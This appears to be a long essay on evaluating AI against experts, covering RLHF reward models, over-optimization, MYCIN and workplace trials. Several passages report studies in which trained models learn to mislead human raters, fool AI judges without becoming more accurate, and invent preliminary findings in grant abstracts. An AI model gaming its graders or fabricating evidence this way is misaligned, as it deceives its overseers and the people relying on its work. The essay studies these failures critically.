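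*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. For human forecasters, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper. This comparison is unsafe because of how Spiro calculates error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Any two forecasters face the same outcome on each question, which pushes their errors in the same direction. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities independently at random, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86. The 0.77 means little without the same calculation for people on the same questions.

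### The same answer for everyone

Outputs can also be too similar even when none of them is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored similarity with software that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

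Answers to unrelated requests are a very easy baseline to beat. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already scored about 0.7 for similarity, though Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

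Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often they would make it today, so the figure alone does not show that the models lack imagination. Across 12 topics, asking for something less obvious cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though more answers could not be classified.

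Some evidence suggests that people vary more than models do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had people and models make choices with no reward for matching or differing, and the models' choices were much more alike.

Similarity in style can be harmless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants have made programs look more alike, down to the use of the arbitrary number 42 to start a random sequence, while approaches to each problem remain diverse. But it also found that in competitions with more uniform entries, scores fell further when the organizers switched from the public leaderboard to the private one. Entrants who looked only at their own programs would have seen no sign of this problem.

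### Many employers, one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, analyzes algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. In their model, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own method or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own methods, because separate methods provide two independent assessments of the candidates instead of one.

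Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were more concerned about the applicants. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), they asked whether monoculture leads the same people to be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues later simulated this with real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview.

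Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, and an interview doesn't guarantee a job offer. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms the firms use. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of actual hiring, firms got the best workers when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Firms got the worst workers when they all used a single randomly chosen model. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity among models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it modeled.

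### The case for copies

Doctors attend similar schools, read the same guidelines and follow the same fashions, so their errors are not independent. Replacing a thousand doctors with copies therefore looks less bad than it would if their errors were independent. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A thousand managers with the same prejudice provide much less protection than a thousand whose errors are independent.

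One algorithm is also easier to inspect and correct. If the copied doctor misreads an illness, 1,000 identical mistakes are easier to notice than 50 scattered ones. One correction then fixes every copy, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors could take years.

This advantage depends on someone learning that the decision was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. If every firm rejects a good candidate, nobody sees how well that candidate would have done, so the algorithm never gets the evidence needed to correct it. Developers may also focus on errors that other systems don't share. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial systems for recognizing speech, emotions and sentiment over three years. When a system improved, cases that its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those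 it did fix.

Consistency can be fairer too. With 1,000 doctors, two patients with the same symptoms may get different treatment depending on which doctor they see. But the philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants' claims are not equal, because some are better qualified. Their reply works less well for patients, who all have a claim to a correct diagnosis. A system that consistently misreads dark skin treats like cases alike, but its mistakes always fall on the same people.

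### Testing whole sets

To detect shared errors, researchers need to give the same cases to several experts and run the AI system on them several times. At a 5% error rate, two experts with independent errors would both be wrong on two or three of 1,000 cases, while two identical systems would both be wrong on 50. Real experts will be somewhere in between, and the overlap in their errors is the right standard for the AI. GDPval can't provide that standard because it had only one human version of each task, though its results could show whether a model keeps failing the same task.

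The test cases should include groups that share a trap, such as ten booking files that all use the same outdated deposit rule. In a test of 220 unrelated tasks, a systematic error might appear only once and look like an isolated mistake.

Raters can also judge outputs as a set. A company that owns 50 golf clubs could have 50 concierges each write a welcome letter, and have the AI write 50 in separate runs. The raters would read both sets, count the different ideas, look for recurring mistakes and say which set they would rather send. A charming opening line becomes embarrassing if a member of three clubs gets it three times. The pooled test that Golub and colleagues ran on exam problems does not replace this comparison, because it combined judgments that people made one problem at a time.

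The experts in such a test must work without AI, or their answers will share its patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected AI had written most of them.

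## Expert judgments as a training signal

A mistake that graders overlook in one golf club's manual usually harms only that club. But if a developer trains a model on the same graders' judgments, their tendency to overlook such mistakes can affect everything the model writes.

Developers often turn preferences into a reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a reward, and assumes that the chance of a grader preferring output A to output B depends only on *d*, A's reward minus B's:

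P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This is the logistic function. A difference of zero gives 50%, a difference of one gives 73% and a difference of three gives 95%. In reverse, if a share *p* of graders prefer A, then

*d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the graders' choices on thousands of pairs, then trains the system to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

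Suppose graders compare two manuals that are identical except that one prints the code to the club's front door. If none of them sees a problem, they split evenly, so *p* is 0.5 and *d* is zero. The system then loses no reward for printing the code, however much that harms the club.

A few graders who notice the door code don't help much. If one in ten always rejects the manual containing it and the rest split evenly, 55% prefer the safe manual, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.20. If 60% of graders prefer a glossy layout, that layout adds 0.41. The reward model would therefore score a glossy manual with the door code above a plain one without it, because the formula uses how many graders prefer a feature but not how much the feature matters.

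### Selection makes hidden flaws more common

Graders can also reward a flaw. They might think a manual is more thorough because it includes the door code. Suppose 1% of the system's manuals include the code, scores follow a bell curve, and including the code raises a manual's score by one standard deviation. For each request, the developer has the system write several manuals and keeps the highest-scoring one.

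| Manuals written for each one kept | Kept manuals with the code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 15% |

The share rises because flawed manuals are concentrated among the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 100 manuals is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. At that score, the ratio of flawed to clean manuals is e² (about seven) times the overall ratio.

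A blind test that the system passed before this selection doesn't cover the system after it. A test of 220 manuals would have included about two door codes before the selection and about 18 after. Repeating the test with the same graders wouldn't help, since they would probably give the new manuals higher marks, partly because of the codes.

Researchers call the general problem over-optimization. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Leo Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between scores and quality grows predictably with the amount of optimization. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round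 helps less than the one before.

Many of these studies replace people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model to supply up to 300,000 preferences for training smaller reward models. The results fit a formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences. That quantity grows by only about 40% from 600 preferences to 300,000, so returns diminish quickly. Because such experiments treat the gold model as always right, they can measure how well a reward model copies its raters but not the harm from raters' blind spots.

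### Did training teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

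| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, reward model for general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tend to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

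Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The program had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the text given to the model. The reward models received none of the story text. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

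Fluri and his colleagues reran the second setting in the table with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as reward rose. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where the program had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

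In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defends withholding the stories as realistic, arguing that people with limited time can't check long articles either. But the team's paper had presented the experiment as standard training and never mentioned that the stories were withheld. The results are poor evidence about training in which raters can check the answers, but are more relevant to raters who lack the information they need, such as the Dutch clinicians who judged discharge summaries without the patients' records.

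### Fooling an AI judge

AI judges provide newer and cleaner evidence. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school math problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgments. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, training did not inflate the acceptance rate.

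Zhou also shows when this kind of failure can be large. If *c* is the share of answers that are correct, then

acceptance rate − *c* = (1 − *c*) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − *c* × (share of correct answers rejected).

The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − *c*, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, it could have reached about 80 percentage points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason first and got about 84% right, the gap was only nine points. The danger is greatest on work the model still does badly, which is also where a developer has the most reason to train it.

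Using several judges helped less than one might hope, because they shared errors. Zhou required judges from three model families to all approve an answer. The panel still accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it, even though the model had trained against only one judge.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. But this works only if the problem has one right answer that the judge can find. Two good concierges would write different manuals from the same booking file, so if a judge wrote its own manual first, a mismatch would not show that the other manual was wrong.

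Letting the judge reason before it scores doesn't by itself prevent models from exploiting it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against such judges scored well by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen an apparent improvement.

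### Rewarding a model for passing as an expert

Developers can also base a model's reward on whether its output can be told apart from an expert's. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one model learns to act like an expert while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the first model's behavior from the expert's. The first model earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the expert's.

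A perfect discriminator would know how often each output comes from the experts and how often from the AI. Shown equal numbers of each, it would put the probability that an output is an expert's at

*p*(expert)/(*p*(expert) + *p*(AI)).

Adversarial imitation has an advantage over quality ratings because it can discourage a dangerous choice without anyone realizing that the choice is dangerous. Suppose concierges print the door code in one manual in 1,000 and the AI prints it in one in 100. In an equal mix of the two, a manual with the code has only a one in 11 chance of being a concierge's, judging by the code alone, so it earns little reward. The discriminator needs a lot of expert work to learn this, since 1,000 manuals by concierges would include the code only about once.

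If the AI matches the experts perfectly, the formula gives 50% for every output and the reward can no longer guide training. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports that training became unstable as the model approached this point, because the critic was close to guessing. Having the critic compare an expert's answer with the model's side by side, and allowing it to call a tie, made the rewards more stable. The method beat other methods that need no answer checker by 13.7 points on number puzzles and 8.2 points on math problems. Its win rate against expert poems was also 19.1 points higher than theirs, though GPT-5 judged the poems.

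In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained the judge as a separate model, which could be much larger than the model it judged, whereas Cai and colleagues had used one model for both roles. The reward was the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the reference answers, which were the examples to imitate. The table compares this method's best results with those of two alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 100.

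| Task | Reward from the judge | Reward from an exact checker | Training directly on the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 94.9 | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Number puzzles in code | 87.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemical formulas | 81.6 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

The judge's feedback could train the model to multiply correctly because the reference answers were all correct. Any wrong answer had to come from the model, so learning to spot wrong answers helped the judge identify the model's output. The comparison with the exact checker somewhat favors the judge, since the team trained the model for longer with the judge. On chemical formulas, training directly on the reference answers worked best.

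The judge also has to keep learning. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues rewarded a model for convincing a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, that its abstracts were real. The reference set contained only biomedical abstracts. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The model wrote varied biomedical abstracts when the judge learned alongside it.

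### Convincing grant proposals without any findings

Bou and colleagues' hardest task was to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant proposal from its title. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. They were wrong 55% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46% to 64%, so they did no better than guessing. When the generated abstract came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, they were wrong 21% to 37% of the time.

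The model had already fooled people 44% of the time before this training, and with samples of this size the rise to 55% could be chance. Results from five AI judges are much clearer evidence that training worked. The model fooled them at most 4% of the time before training and about 35% after, so they could still usually identify the generated abstract.

The generated abstracts increasingly based their hypotheses on what Bou and colleagues call "purported preliminary findings". The model was given only a title and had no findings to report, but it earned reward by inventing some because real proposals describe preliminary results. Readers in the study could not distinguish these abstracts from real ones and had no way to know whether anyone had done the experiments. Submitting such an abstract to a funder would be research misconduct. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both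 the model and the judge as a next step.

### Does imitation stop at expert level?

If a model is rewarded for passing as an expert, its ideal strategy is to match the experts' work, including their mistakes. An answer better than any expert's would show that it came from the model, just as Feigenbaum's "ultraintelligent" computer would fail his test.

But the limit depends on the reference answers, which can be better than one person's ordinary work. The reference answers for multiplication were exact products, which few people could work out in their heads. A golf club could limit its references to manuals that several concierges had corrected. A model that learned from the best specialists in many fields could also do more than any one of them.

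Adversarial imitation doesn't guarantee that a model stays within the range of expert behavior, because the judge can miss rare differences. If the total variation distance between the model and the experts is 0.01, any event can be up to one percentage point more likely with the model. If one in 100,000 manuals written by concierges causes a disaster, the rate could be about 1,000 times as high for manuals written by the AI.

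Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a way to limit this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator keeps a set of theories about how the expert behaves. It gives each possible action the lowest probability assigned by any theory it is still considering. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the expert what to do. If concierges print the code in 1 of every 50 manuals under one theory and 1 of every 100,000 under another, the imitator prints it on its own in at most 1 of every 100,000.

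As long as the true theory stays in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the expert to take any given action without asking for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove an upper limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would be unlikely under the expert, and show that requests for help become rare. The guarantee holds only if the true theory was among those the imitator considered and an expert is available when it asks. Even then, the imitator can cause disasters as often as the expert would.

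### Can an AI grader supply the rewards?

Experts are expensive, so developers would like to replace them with AI graders in training. An AI grader that passes the alternative annotator test agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, which might seem good enough.

Whether an AI grader is good enough depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose two graders each pick the better manual in 60% of pairs, so they look equally good in a test of agreement. The first makes random mistakes, so if it judged a pair 101 times, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The second always prefers the longer manual, which happens to be the better one in 60% of pairs. It would give the same answer all 101 times, and training on its judgments would produce longer and longer manuals.

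Random errors in expert judgments do less damage than systematic ones because a reward model learns from many judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors shrink the difference in reward between two outputs but leave the better one ahead. Systematic errors give the worse output the higher reward, and training then makes the model produce more outputs like it.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment illustrates how little a reward's agreement with raters guarantees about the results of training on it. Their reward for passing two simple tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Training on that reward still made wrong programs more convincing.

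*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compares two methods for getting models to describe hidden behaviors they were trained to have, such as switching to French after a certain code word. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each description was right. To check these judgments, one of the researchers and two stronger AI models rated a sample without seeing GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts. The three agreed with one another (kappa of 0.64 to 0.66) more than with GPT-5.4 mini (0.41 to 0.61), which suggests that its errors were systematic.

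The grader's errors were also concentrated in certain behaviors. When it accepted a description of the French switching, 25 of 28 ratings by people and AI models agreed, but only three of 29 agreed when it accepted a description of a habit of phrasing answers as requests for cooperation. After correcting for such errors, Kutsyk and Zieliński still found the same method ahead in six of seven settings. The grader was therefore useful for comparing the two methods, but it would have been risky as a reward, because a model could have earned more by giving the kinds of wrong description that the grader accepts. The corrections are rough, as each used only about seven responses per verdict, and three volunteers agreed with the grader less than the others did.

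Experts sometimes barely agree with one another. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals. When they worked alone, they agreed with colleagues on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% among judgments they were strongly confident in, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met that standard.

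Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs from the clearest cases. They estimate that experts are right on these pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, scored 60%, and the others did about as well as guessing. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Developers can cancel much of that error by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

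The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, although they were told not to focus on that, and averaging doesn't fix this error. Hiding the question from the models raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer who used these judgments to reward a research assistant would probably get proposals that answer the question closely, whether or not the research is worth doing.

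### Sound uses of expert judgments

Expert judgments are a good training signal for qualities that experts can check, such as whether a manual follows instructions and is easy to read. Developers can protect against some of the errors that experts can't check for by measuring them separately and keeping that measurement out of the reward. Zhou did this with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw. For manuals, developers could search a sample for door codes after every round of training and stop training if the codes become more common.

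AI-written examples can also replace some expert-written ones if experts rate them as equal and hidden flaws are rare enough. A model trained on a random sample of the AI-written examples should produce flaws at roughly the sample's rate. If the developer keeps only the examples graders like best, the flaw rate can rise, as it did in the table of door codes, so the developer should check the examples for flaws after selecting them.

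AI graders are safer for comparing finished systems than for training new ones, provided that neither system was trained using the grader's scores and that experts have checked a sample of its judgments on both. During training, developers need to check the grader again as the model changes, because its accuracy on earlier outputs may not carry over to those of a model that has learned to score well with it.

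The trained model then needs its own blind comparison. The graders should have the source files, and none of their judgments should have contributed to the reward. The planted errors should include convincing ones, such as an invented confirmation from the accounts office, because training may have removed the mistakes that graders find easily.

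## Replacing expert work in practice

A model that passes a fresh blind comparison can look ready to take over the experts' work. The argument for letting it do so has six premises:

1. Experts judged the system's work equal to a professional's.
2. The tested cases resemble the ones the employer will give it.
3. The employer needs only the finished output from its experts.
4. The system's failures are no more harmful than the experts', and no more likely to come all at once.
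5. The employer's existing checks will catch the system's faults as well as they catch the experts'.
6. The match will last.

If these premises are all true, the employer loses no quality by switching and saves most of what the experts cost. A blind comparison can show that the ratings are equal, and realistic tasks make the result more relevant to the job, but the comparison gives much less support to the other premises.

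### MYCIN

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. It applied several hundred if-then rules, based on specialists' judgments, to the facts a doctor typed in about a patient. MYCIN outscored Stanford's specialists in a blind comparison, but no hospital used it routinely.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with human prescribers. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The team added what the patients' own doctors had prescribed, put all the prescriptions in the same format and sent them to eight meningitis specialists at other institutions, who didn't know that a computer was involved. These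 eight specialists rated a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight raters | Treatable infections left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
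| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, which could easily be chance. Its lack of failures in the last column is also weak evidence, because a program that failed to cover one treatable infection in four would still have no failures in ten cases about 6% of the time.

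*The Problem of Evaluation*, by MYCIN's developers, reports that any two raters agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. A graduate student later calculated that the raters' own prescriptions would have scored an average of 70% with the other raters. MYCIN had matched Stanford's faculty, but four of the eight raters would have outscored it.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a later version of the paper, said that MYCIN's effect on patient care still had to be studied. The team had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. The prescribers in the comparison had received a finished summary of each patient. On a ward, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log in and answer 50 or 60 questions by typing, many of them about lab results already stored on other Stanford computers. When MYCIN's computer was busy, this could take up to an hour. Most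 doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes these obstacles, along with a shortage of funding and the departure of two medical colleagues. The developers had expected a program that performed well on an important problem to spread by itself, and later called this naive. "Acceptability is different from high performance," they wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work*.

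MYCIN's developers stopped work on it in late 1978, months before the evaluation results appeared in print. Over the next five years, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed how doctors treated several common infections. Nobody updated MYCIN's rules, so its 65% score soon reflected agreement with outdated practice.

Today's systems can read medical records, accept ordinary language and look up recent guidelines, so they avoid much of what held MYCIN back. But nobody could have predicted MYCIN's problems from its ratings, and a modern system could have different problems that its ratings don't show.

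### How realistic are the tested cases?

Graders considered 89% of GDPval's tasks well specified by the standards of their jobs. But when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in a file, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models' win rates were also highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

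The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. In GDPval's first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard.

The index contains 240 projects in fields that include architecture, game development, product design and video. Most were bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Evaluators compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work.

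The evaluators knew which files were the human reference, which may have made them harsher. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Agents have since improved quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Part of the gain came from a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

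At that rate, a client who replaced every freelancer with the agent would still get unacceptable work on more than half of these projects. If the client could tell in advance which projects the agent would do well, they could replace freelancers on those alone. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, so the sample leaves out some of the harder parts of freelancing.

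An employer can get more relevant evidence by testing AI on its own work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and applied the standards it uses for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. These results are good evidence about replacing Epoch's staff, but an employer with different work, such as a golf club, would need to run its own test.

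### Good answers don't always lead to good results

Experts often do more than answer questions. A doctor works out what a worried patient hasn't mentioned, and a concierge notices that a guest has misread the manual. A system can write excellent answers and still miss these things.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

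| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. In more than half of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out important information. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

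The three models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but developers can't assume they do. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and that simulated patients did better than real ones.

Studies of clinics in Kenya have tested giving AI advice to trained staff. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and show a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The timing took several attempts to get right. When the advice arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change.

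*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several members of the research team worked for OpenAI, which made the model, or for Penda.

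A randomized trial in the same network found a similar pattern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Reviewers judged the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better, but treatment failed for 2.2% of the AI group's patients and 2.0% of the other group's. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the AI group's odds of treatment failure were an estimated 23% lower, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

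Better diagnoses could still be useful despite the trial's result. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a valuable tool would prevent few failures within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that the true effect could be as large as 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The tool cost only four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Still, the reviewers' ratings alone would have suggested a clearer benefit to patients.

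These trials tested AI as an assistant, and some results suggest that the people were the weaker part. An expert panel judged the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6%. However, the panel also rated 42 of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a system working alone would have acted on those too.

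AI working alone has also matched or beaten experts. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, it found about as many breast cancers as radiologists did using standard reading. Bean and colleagues cite two other studies, one of chest X-rays and one of diagnostic problems, in which AI alone did better than doctors, whether or not the doctors had AI help. The case for replacement is stronger for this kind of work because the system receives nearly everything it needs at the start and the expert mainly provides a definite judgment. But the studies didn't test other work radiologists may do, such as explaining results to patients.

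### How review changes the savings

If an employer doesn't know which outputs are bad, someone has to check them. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, or one-ninetieth of the expert's time, and its work was good enough to replace the expert's in 39% of cases. If a reviewer checks everything and an expert redoes the other 61%, the average time per task is

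4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The speedup falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the process would take longer than having the expert do the work from the start.

The same calculation shows how the savings depend on what the employer will accept:

| How the employer uses the system | Tasks an expert redoes | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
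| GPT-5, no review | 0% | 90× |
| GPT-5, redo everything worse than the expert's | 61% | 1.12× |
| GPT-5, redo only what isn't fit for use | 18% | 2.2× |
| Instant, perfect system, still reviewed | 0% | 3.7× |

The 18% comes from GDPval's severity audit, in which other experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. Many employers would accept the other losing outputs. The last row is the limit for any system as long as each review takes 109 minutes, so the very large savings in the replacement argument depend on dropping most of the review.

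These estimates may understate AI's advantage. Reviewers get faster with practice, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out the time employers already spend reviewing people's work. If every expert's version also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's advantage would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

But the calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every inferior output. Suppose they caught only 44%, the share of planted errors that Dong and colleagues' raters caught. The expert would redo fewer tasks and the process would seem 1.8 times as fast as the expert alone, but 34% of all tasks would end with an unnoticed inferior version. An employer who measured only time saved would therefore see careless review as an improvement.

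### What reviewers can still catch

A reviewer who can't tell AI work from a colleague's can still find mistakes in it. The argument for replacement wrongly assumes that such a reviewer has nothing to add. A manager can check the deposit stated in a manual against the booking file without knowing who wrote the manual. Williams and colleagues' reviewers found the extra errors in AI discharge summaries the same way, by checking the summaries against the patients' notes.

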